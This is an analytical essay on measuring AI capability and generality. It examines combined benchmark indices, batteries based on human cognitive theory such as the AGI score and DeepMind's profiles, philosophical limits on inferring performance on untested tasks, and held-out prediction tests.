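On this account, progress on both scales sped up in 2024 because both had come to depend on tests with many steps just as developers were training models for such tests. WeirdML fits the account because it is a single benchmark and showed no acceleration, but one benchmark is not much evidence. A group of mathematics benchmarks did show acceleration, and Lewis replies that the later tests in that group also have steeper slopes. The acceleration may still be real, but the time horizon supports it less than a scale with unrelated tasks would.

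### Epoch AI's position and the uses that survive

The FAQ, which Lewis discusses in his essay, describes the index as linear, so that in theory "a 10 point jump should be equally 'impressive'" at any level. Other things people care about need not be linear in index points, it adds, but a steeper trend does mean faster progress. The scores themselves don't guarantee that equal jumps are equally impressive. In an early version of the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the data on older models were sparse and that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step less noticeable. Lewis instead thinks the step sizes came from the index's assumptions.

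Epoch AI's better defence is that its results are stable. Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time, and the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55. They also compared benchmarks with and without published results from leading developers. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on those with published results, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference could easily have been chance. These checks show that no small group of tests drives the trend. They do not resolve Lewis's objection, because the benchmarks that remain after random removal will contain the same shift towards reasoning as the full set.

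Several uses of the index do not require equal units. The most obvious is ranking models, as long as users do not read too much into small differences. In the summer of 2026, the top four models scored within 1.5 points of one another, and each had a 90% interval about 6 points wide. The ranking also depends somewhat on the mix of tests. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight.

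The index can also estimate scores missing from the score matrix. A model with 150 points should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, even if nobody has tested it on either benchmark. These estimates would stay the same if we stretched the capability scale and adjusted the curves to match, so Lewis's objection does not affect them. They can still be wrong for a specialised model, and they are available only for benchmarks whose difficulty and slope have already been estimated from other models' scores.

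Of the uses of a combined index, detecting a change in the pace of progress depends most on assumptions. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which capabilities suddenly began to improve twice as fast. With a moderate amount of noise, it detected the change within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method detected every one, only about 40% of the accelerations it reported would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to investigate.

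The simulated benchmarks also became harder at a steady rate and stayed the same type, so the simulation could not show what happens when designers switch to a new type of test. One way to check a real alarm would be to compare models from before and after the break using only benchmarks that predate it, but the newer models may already be close to full marks on them.

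## Batteries built on a theory of human abilities

The abilities measured by an ordinary combined index depend on which benchmarks exist and which still distinguish between the latest models. Some researchers would rather use a theory of the human mind to choose the tests. If the theory correctly lists the parts of general intelligence, a battery that tests every part would leave nothing out, and a high total would have a clear meaning.

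### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

These batteries usually use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge, from crystallised intelligence, which is what a person has learned. His student John Horn added further abilities, such as visual processing and speed. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores and published a similar structure in 1993. Later psychologists merged Carroll's account with Cattell and Horn's.

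The merged theory is a hierarchy with three levels, based on which tests people tend to do well on together. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction and associative memory. Narrow abilities that correlate strongly form a broad ability, such as fluid reasoning, at the middle level. The broad abilities correlate too, so the top level is a general factor, g. More than a century of factor analysis supports this structure, but all of that evidence is about how people differ from one another. Since about 2000, nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to people individually have followed this structure.

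### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns the theory into a battery for AI. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The battery covers ten broad abilities worth ten points each, and a score of 100% would count as AGI. The 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the merged theory.

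| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what was recently learned | 0 | 0 |
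| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-5, but Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the score still listed only these two totals in August 2026, and nobody appears to have published a later one.

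The totals also depend on how the battery divides up abilities. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which people largely learn at school, together supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. If we merged them into one ability and weighted the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-5 would score 47% and GPT-4 19%. The human theory lists the three separately, but it doesn't imply that each should count as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth.

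Hendrycks and colleagues' battery is a list of tasks with no fixed set of questions. Anyone can check by hand whether a model can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time, so two assessors may arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and do not offer the score as a direct predictor of automation. The score is therefore a measure of human-like breadth, not a forecast of how well a model would do a job such as running a café.

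Whether a model counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) considered the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but failed under the human-abilities definition and under definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. There is still no agreed standard. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Nvidia's chief executive gave no definition or threshold when he said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

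### How much one ability can make up for another

GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57%. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one score is zero.

The choice between the two means depends on how far strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another. With the arithmetic mean, ten extra points in mathematics fully offset ten fewer in memory, and a model that could retain nothing new could still score 90%. The geometric mean is zero if any ability scores zero, so a model that is perfect in nine abilities but scores zero in the tenth gets the same overall score as a model that fails at everything.

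Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on a family of means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1, Mₚ is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. The coherence score is the average of Mₚ over p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

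Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and the weakest part of an engineered system often limits the whole. Fourati also takes the positive correlations between people's scores on different cognitive tests (the positive manifold) as a sign that abilities reinforce one another, although that is only one possible explanation.

The coherence score depends heavily on whether an assessor records a zero or a very small number. The table shows GPT-5's published profile with only the score for long-term memory storage changed.

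| Storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% | 22% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 36% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 54% |

The first percentage point of storage raises the coherence score by about 14 points, and the next 29 raise it by about 18. This sensitivity near zero is a serious weakness when people award the marks by hand. The 22% in the table differs from Fourati's 24% because Fourati used a version of the profile that totalled 58% and replaced each zero with a tiny positive number. The same replacement gave GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although the exact value is zero.

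Fourati also compares the coherence scores with results on hard reasoning benchmarks. Depending on the version, GPT-5 scored roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. That is closer to 24% than to 58%, but percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by accident, and this match probably did not last. A later model, GPT-5.5, scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. If it still had no long-term storage, its coherence score could not have exceeded about 36%, even with full marks on everything else.

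The arithmetic mean and the coherence score each apply a single rule for how far strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, whatever the abilities and whatever the model is used for. But a model that cannot hear can still prove theorems, and skill in mathematics will not help it take a spoken order in a café. The software around a model can also make up for a weakness. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in interactive environments whose goals they have to work out for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with a standard set-up that, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a different set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests, AGI Society reports. This retention is much briefer than long-term storage, but the 37-point difference shows how much a weakness in memory can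 depend on the set-up.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

A framework that Google DeepMind released in March 2026 avoids the problem of compensation by having no total. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, draw on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more broadly. (Burnell also led the 2023 factor analysis of 29 models.) They list eight basic faculties:

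- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the other eight, bring the list to ten. The list leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas the AGI score gives it the same weight as reasoning.

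The evaluator first gives the model a wide range of unpublished tasks for each faculty. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile shows what percentage of these adults the model outperformed in each faculty. A buyer can see from it, for example, that a model is strong at reasoning but weak at social cognition, which a total score would not show.

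Burnell and colleagues describe a model that scores below the human median on any of ten faculties as having significant cognitive weaknesses. Few people would meet that standard. If people's scores on each faculty are normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. A model that falls below the median on one faculty might therefore still be as versatile as an ordinary adult.

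The framework was also still a plan when it was published. Its profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Why a pass may mean less for a model

The main objection to both batteries concerns the use of human tests in the first place. It has three premises and a conclusion.

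1. A short test supports a wide conclusion about a person because human abilities and errors follow patterns. People who pass tend to have other abilities that the test left out, and people who misunderstand a subject do so in a few familiar ways.
2. Psychologists and examiners learned these patterns from people.
3. Language models may combine abilities, and make errors, in ways that people do not.
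4. A model's pass therefore does not support the wide conclusion unless someone shows that the patterns hold for models too.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalises the part about errors. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible definition or example as valid or invalid. One interpretation, f\*, is correct, and people hold only a limited set of others. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A keystone is a set of questions, as small as possible, that nobody with a mistaken human interpretation can answer without error. A person who passes it must hold f\*, so an examiner needs no further questions.

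A model has "potemkin understanding" if it passes the keystone but its interpretation is not f\*. The paper's abstract concludes that human tests are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. That condition is stricter than the argument needs, because a test would also be valid if it happened to catch the errors that only models make. But an examiner who has only taught people has no particular reason to expect their test to catch those errors.

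Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such cases by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, writing their own and editing incomplete ones. They got about 28% of the classifications wrong and failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The published failure rate for classification is 0.55 because it is doubled so that guessing would give 1. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that did not follow it, and then recognised that the verse did not rhyme.

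A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study has no human comparison group. The missing comparison group is a real gap, since the study's argument depends on people doing better than models. But the critique wrongly halves all three failure rates, when only the classification rate had been doubled.

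The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and some of the inconsistency had already begun to shrink in reasoning models. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to judge examples they had written themselves, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. But in another experiment, o3-mini wrote new questions on a topic it had answered correctly, then graded right and deliberately wrong answers to them, and about a third of its grades were wrong.

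### The same tests given to people and models

The neuropsychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues published in March 2026 include a small human comparison. In the spatial working memory test, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes that cannot contain one. The score is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of moves that were not wasted. Eleven people averaged 0.96 on an easy version with pictures and 0.88 on a harder one. When they could see a record of their earlier moves, their average over all versions rose to 0.98, so remembering was the difficult part.

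Although the ten models always had the full record, several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the pictures came with a text description that added no new information. Unlike the people, who had trouble keeping track of what they had seen, the models had trouble using information they had been given.

In Raven's matrices, puzzles with a missing picture, people did worse on a version made of letters and symbols, while models generally found the pictures harder. Nine people solved 43% to 44% of the letter-and-symbol version, against 81% for people in an earlier study who did the picture version. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both versions measure fluid intelligence, because psychologists define it as independent of the medium. But that definition comes from research on people, so it doesn't guarantee that a model that reasons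 well about letters will reason well about pictures.

They also checked whether the test conditions that were hard for people were also hard for each model. Two people's rankings of the conditions by difficulty typically correlated at 0.79. GPT-5's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.79, but for the other eight models the correlation was near zero or negative. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models in the study, so models' error patterns may be becoming more like people's as models improve, but the study had too few people and test conditions to tell.

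They also found that models' combined scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven ordinary benchmarks, which counts against the objection. A human test can therefore still help to rank models, even when they fail at different parts of it. But a ranking does not show which other abilities a model has or how good they are, so the test supports much weaker conclusions about a model than about a person. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, a combination that would suggest severe amnesia in a person. Ilić and Gignac also tried to fit a theory of human intelligence to open models, and found that models' scores do not necessarily group as people's do.

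### Human abilities as a checklist

Defenders of these batteries can accept most of this and reply that they use human abilities only as a checklist. Burnell and colleagues take this position. Their framework concerns what a system can do, whatever mechanism it uses, and they think some parts of human cognition will probably be irrelevant to machines. They avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores because that division describes the brain.

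The reply is a good defence of coverage. Ordinary benchmarks test what developers want to sell or improve, while a list based on human abilities draws attention to abilities that nobody has worked on. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term storage is useful even if storage is not a separate ability inside the model. A failure on a well-made test shows something the model did not do, even without a theory of how the abilities are related.

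However, if the reply is right and the ten abilities are just a checklist, full marks on all ten show only that a model can do the listed tasks and others very like them. Calling that result AGI would be a matter of definition and would not settle whether the model could run a café. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers have not yet established how each faculty relates to performance in real work, and they recommend testing a system on the actual job before deploying it.

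A checklist based on people can also omit abilities that people take for granted, because a century of factor analysis would have missed any ability that nearly all adults have to the same degree. Examiners seldom check whether someone who has just explained a rhyme scheme can recognise a rhyme while writing a verse. A battery for models needs to test such abilities, and its designers will have to find them by studying how models fail.

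## Why inference from tested to untested tasks needs assumptions

Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks presented as measures of a general ability to the museum in the 1974 children's book *Grover and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Museum*. Grover, a Muppet monster, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. After walking through rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else", which leads outside. Step 4 of the inference goes from tested tasks to untested ones, which correspond to everything outside the museum.

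Raji and colleagues use two examples, ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tasks that its designers offered as a test of general language understanding. They argue that if these benchmarks tested a general ability, the designers would have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability. The tasks look more like "samples of convenience", drawn from whatever was easily available. Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, and they accept that GLUE could in principle test one fairly specific kind of generalisation, namely whether a model can use what it learned about language from one task on another.

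An opinion poll may estimate a result well even though it leaves out nearly all the voters, because the pollster has a list of voters and a procedure for drawing names from it. Benchmark designers usually have no such list of tasks and no procedure for sampling from one, so they need some other reason to think that untested tasks resemble tested ones.

### Many rules fit the same results

An intelligence test might include the question "What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8?" The expected answer is 10. But Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58.

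The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with an invented colour. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Until then, every emerald examined and found to be green is also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colours for emeralds that nobody examines before that date. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that it is therefore not enough to tell people to extend past patterns into the future, because there are always several patterns and they conflict.

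The same argument applies to test scores. Call a model "test-bound" if it succeeds at every task that someone tries it on by the end of this year and fails at every other task. A model with full marks on a whole battery of tests fits "capable of everything" and "test-bound" equally well. The odd hypothesis about emeralds is only a philosopher's device, but a similar hypothesis about language models is more plausible, because developers train for the kinds of task that appear in tests, and a model could be good at those and poor at the rest.

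*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general point by counting. If there are n questions with k possible answers each, and we know the answers to m of them, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ complete sets of answers fit what we know. For any open question, each of the k answers appears in equally many of these sets. For example, suppose a model has passed the first eight of ten pass-or-fail tasks and the last two are untested. Four patterns of results are still possible, and the model passes the ninth task in two of them.

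Models with good scores have usually done well on new tasks in the past, but that record is also a finite set of results, so the same count applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature answers questions by a fixed rule and dies if it gets one wrong. If the first generation contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can favour good rules only if some rules were more common at the start.

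The count shows that test results and logic alone never determine the result of the next case. It does not imply a 50% chance of success on the ninth task, which would follow only if the four patterns were equally probable. Preferring 10 over 58 requires an assumption from outside the data, though that assumption may be a good one.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved a related result about learning methods, the no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 prediction methods. Every method gets all three predictions right in exactly one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one. If the eight histories are equally likely,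 every method is right half the time on average, including one that always expects the opposite of what happened before.

The No Free Lunch theorem also applies to procedures for choosing a learning method. In cross-validation, a researcher tests several learning methods on held-back data and keeps the one that predicts it best. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) explains that keeping the worst one would work equally well on average over all possible problems.

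The average makes the drastic assumption that every possible problem has the same weight. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, because even after a hundred tasty breakfasts the next one would still be a fifty-fifty guess. The theorem therefore does not show that all learning methods are equally good in our world, and Wolpert says he uses the equal weights as a mathematical tool and does not recommend them as a belief. But a method's success depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on, and Wolpert adds that showing the world to be more orderly than this would not tell anyone which method suits it.

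Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker statement that does not require weighting all situations equally. For any method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Every such method has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, and it does badly where that preference is wrong. No learner can therefore be best at everything, but a buyer cannot use this result to work out whether a particular model would be bad at learning to run a café.

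*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies this to artificial general intelligence. If learning well always depends on a bias that suits some range of tasks, calling a system a general learner means little without naming the range.

### Two definitions of intelligence that name a range of tasks

Legg and Hutter choose the widest range they can, which is every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward in it never exceeds 1. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

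Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight, and ten extra bits cut it to about a thousandth. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, which also favours 10 over 58.

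*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, because a task that is short to describe in one language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter expect the difference to be small for reasonable languages. Ebtekar and colleagues, who include Hutter, accept that almost any preference can count as simplicity in some language. They propose measuring simplicity relative to the information someone already has, rather than on one absolute scale.

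No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. A test can only sample some of the environments, so step 4 would come up again. Even the exact value would be of little use to a café owner, because if the shortest description of the café took 1,000 bits, the café could add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the total. An agent could fail there completely with almost no effect on its universal intelligence.

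Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present is the range of tasks that matter to people. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a stated range, or scope:

I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ω θ Σ p(C) × G / (P + E)]

The sum runs over the possible courses of practice C that bring the system to the required skill θ, each with its probability p(C). The weight ω is the value of having that skill. P is the share of the solution that the system contained before practice, and E is the relevant new information it received during practice. G, the difficulty of generalising, is the share of the solution supplied by neither the starting system nor the simplest program that handles the practice cases.

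Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with G = 0.6, and both started with P = 0.1. If one needed E = 0.2 and the other E = 0.8, the first scores 0.6/0.3 = 2 and the second 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, a threefold difference. Chollet divides by knowledge and practice (P + E) because a developer with unlimited amounts of them can "buy" any level of skill at a given task, and that skill is not evidence of skill at other tasks.

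He also gives an example in which the simplest rule fails. A learner sees that the point −0.75 is labelled false and the point 0.15 is labelled true. The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

Applying this definition to a language model would require knowing what the model had already learned, which outsiders rarely know. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are a practical substitute, but Aguilera Briones warns that they may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. If so, generalising from a high score would require an argument that this aptitude extends to other tasks in the definition's scope.

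### Whether generality needs a hidden cause

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that evaluators stop asking about intelligence and measure generality. They define it as a model's expected performance over a task distribution Q:

generality of M = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(M, t) is the score of model M on task t, from 0 to 1. They contrast this with realism, the view that a hidden property I(M) produces all the scores, so that f(M, t) = gₜ(I(M)) for some function gₜ that belongs to the task.

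The definition of generality doesn't need a hidden property, because a model with unrelated skills would still have an average score. Realism as formulated fits any score matrix, since we could give each model a serial number I(M) and let gₜ map that number to the model's score on task t. The hidden property becomes testable only when we restrict the functions gₜ, for example by requiring every score to rise with a single number, as common item response models do. Such restrictions also make prediction possible, because they connect scores on one task to scores on another. Dropping the hidden property avoids a doubtful assumption, but it also removes one way of reasoning about untested tasks.

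Dhar and colleagues support their view with a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One pursues generality, trains her robot for all three sports and succeeds. Another assumes a fixed set of tasks and trains his robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The example is a good reason to train for polo, but it does not show how either robot would do at a fourth sport.

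They also argue that an average is not enough, because one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore add a second measure, generality, defined as 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes over levels of difficulty. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a spread of 0.29 and a generality of about 3.5. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 4 has a spread of 2.3 and a generality of only 0.43, although it can do everything the first model can and more. Generality may describe how evenly a model performs, but it is misleading unless the evaluator also reports how much the model can do.

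### How many tasks a random sample would need

The average over a task distribution has one great advantage, which is that sampling theory can estimate it without any account of how the tasks are related. If an evaluator draws n tasks independently from Q and measures the model's score on each exactly, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of the sample average:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives a 95% margin of

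ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

With 39 tasks, about the number of benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, the margin is √(3.69/78) = 0.22. A model that averaged 0.70 could have a true average from 0.48 to 0.92. To reduce the margin to 0.05, the evaluator would need about 740 tasks.

The inequality holds even in the worst case, where every score is either 0 or 1. If we knew that the standard deviation of scores across tasks was only 0.2, the usual normal approximation would give a margin of about 0.06 for 39 tasks.

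Adding questions to each task does not solve the problem. Dhar and colleagues' derivation has two sources of error, one that shrinks with the number of questions per task and one that shrinks with the number of tasks. Their final formula combines these into one error that shrinks with the total number of questions, a step that does not follow. For 39 tasks with 1,000 questions each, treating all 39,000 questions as independent draws would give a margin of 0.007. But the evaluator has still seen only 39 tasks, so the worst-case margin is 0.22 even if she measures each one perfectly.

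### Why batteries are not random samples

All these margins depend on drawing the tasks at random from Q, and for most batteries nobody has written Q down. Designers choose tasks because a computer or an expert can grade them, because people currently care about them, and because today's models do badly on them. Each of these reasons can bias the average, and a larger sample does not remove the bias.

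Suppose half the tasks in a distribution are easy to grade, and a model succeeds at 80% of those and 40% of the others. Its true average is 60%. A benchmark made only of the easy-to-grade tasks would give a score of about 80%, and adding more of them would not bring the score closer to 60%.

Choosing hard tasks can distort comparisons between models as well as their individual scores. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) describes a common procedure in which the designer runs an existing model on a pool of examples and keeps only those it gets wrong. Suppose the existing model solves 70 of 100 tasks, and the designer keeps the other 30. A new model also solves 70 of the 100, including 15 of the 30 that were kept. On the benchmark, the old model scores 0% and the new one 50%, although they are equally good over the whole pool.

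Developers then train towards the tests, which raises scores on the tested kinds of task more than it raises the average over Q. Filtering for hard tasks lowers test scores and this training raises them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Random sampling is sometimes possible, as when a hospital tests a model on a random selection of its own past cases. But even a perfect estimate of the average does not show how well the model will do on a particular task. If a model's average score over Q is exactly 0.9, at most a fifth of the tasks, by weight, can have scores of 0.5 or less, because a larger share would pull the average below 0.9. A buyer who picks a task from Q at random therefore has at most a one in five chance of getting one of these low-scoring tasks. But the average does not identify those tasks, and running a café may be one of them, so a buyer who already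 knows that she wants to run a café cannot rely on this limit.

### What a varied battery can support

Defenders of step 4 can reply that all science extrapolates. Engineers do not test a bridge under every possible load, and doctors prescribe drugs to people who were not in the trial. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the *Nature* commentary by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, concludes that some AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. If a critic answers every new success by predicting failure on the next untested task, no result could count against the critic's view.

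This reply is right about the standard of proof. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that an inference can rest on assumptions about the case at hand, and that induction does not need a general guarantee that the world is orderly. Wolpert observes that scientists argue about almost every bias in learning except the one behind testing a theory on new data, even though that bias is hard to express mathematically. The disagreement is then about which assumptions a battery of tests needs and whether they are reasonable.

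Varied tests help because they can distinguish between explanations that similar tests may not. Suppose a model's ability is either broad, with a 90% chance of success on any task in some large range, or narrow, with a 90% chance on tasks like those in its training and 50% on the rest. Success on ten more tasks like the training ones would not favour either explanation. Success on three independent tasks unlike the training ones would favour "broad" by (0.9/0.5)³, or about 5.8 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then give "broad" a probability of about 85%. The calculation depends on judging which tasks are unlike the training ones, and people who have not seen the training data can only guess.

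Predicting results prevents people from adjusting the explanation afterwards to fit them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, object that nothing can refute the claim that larger models will unexpectedly gain new abilities unless someone specifies which abilities will appear and when. They want exact abilities predicted before developers scale up their models. Anyone who claims that a test battery reveals broad ability should likewise name tasks outside the battery and predict the scores on them.

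Testing a wider variety of tasks cannot refute the "test-bound" hypothesis, because it predicts success on every task that anyone tries. However, evaluators can remove the main reason for taking its more plausible variant seriously by choosing the tasks after the developer has finished training the model and keeping them secret. The developer then cannot have trained the model for those particular tasks, and good results would support a claim such as "this model will succeed at about the same share of further tasks chosen in the same way". Murty and colleagues similarly want any claim about a capability to name both the capability and the evaluator. They draw a comparison with the randomness of a coin toss, which is random enough for someone watching with the naked eye but not for someone with sensors and a fast computer.

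Even a modest claim about untested tasks assumes that they resemble the tested ones in the respects that affect success. This assumption is often reasonable when the new tasks come from the same evaluators. But running a café, for example, takes months of dealing with suppliers, staff and customers, and mistakes in the first week can cause trouble in the tenth. If every tested task ended within a day, even excellent and correctly predicted results would not show whether this difference affects success.

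## Whether batteries predict results on tests left out

Step 4 of the inference needs assumptions about how untested tasks resemble tested ones. Researchers can check how well such assumptions have worked so far through held-out prediction, in which they hide some results they already have, predict them from the rest, and compare the predictions with the real scores.

To illustrate the procedure with the invented score matrix, suppose we hide Model B's score on office work. Models A, C and D averaged 75, 45 and 25 on the other three tests and scored 55, 45 and 25 on office work. The best-fitting straight line through these points predicts about 49 for Model B, which averaged 62 on the other tests. Its actual score is 35. We would have come closer by ignoring Model B's results and guessing 42, the other models' average on office work. A battery's prediction is therefore impressive only if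 it beats simple guesses like this one.

### One average against several factors

Zhu applied this test to the 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks in which he had found a single dominant factor. He set aside each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and divided the configurations into five groups. Using four of the groups, he extracted three factors from the other eleven benchmarks and fitted a formula that predicts the missing benchmark from those factors. He then applied the formula to the fifth group, and repeated the procedure with a different group left out each time until every configuration had a prediction. For comparison, he did the same using only the mean of the other eleven scores.

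| What the prediction uses | Variance explained on the economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 46% |
| Mean of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| First of the three factors alone | 11% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 80% |

Before collecting the data, Zhu predicted that several factors would do better than one index. They did, but they reduced the typical error by only about 9%. The improvement was clear on three of the four benchmarks and uncertain on the fourth. His baseline was the mean of the other benchmarks, which is much harder to beat than the first factor.

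The result depends on the prediction method, which his plan had not specified. Both linear methods, which add up weighted inputs, did better with the three factors. Both tree-based methods, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs, did better with the mean on all four benchmarks. With one of these, a random forest, using the three factors instead of the mean lowered the explained variance from about three quarters to about half. A likely reason is that the factors spread a model's general level over three numbers. A linear method can add them together again, but a tree has to approximate the sum with many cut-offs, and 96 rows are too few for that. The linear methods had lower errors, so their results deserve more weight.

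Zhu's structural test found no separate economic factor, yet several factors predicted the economic benchmarks better than one number did. These results are compatible because a group of tests can be too indistinct to pass the cutoff for a factor and still improve predictions considerably. In the earlier invented battery of eight academic tests and four office-work tests, parallel analysis would also keep only one factor. But if we leave out one office-work test, the mean of the other eleven explains 68% of its variance, while separate averages for the academic and office-work tests, with the best weights, explain 81%.

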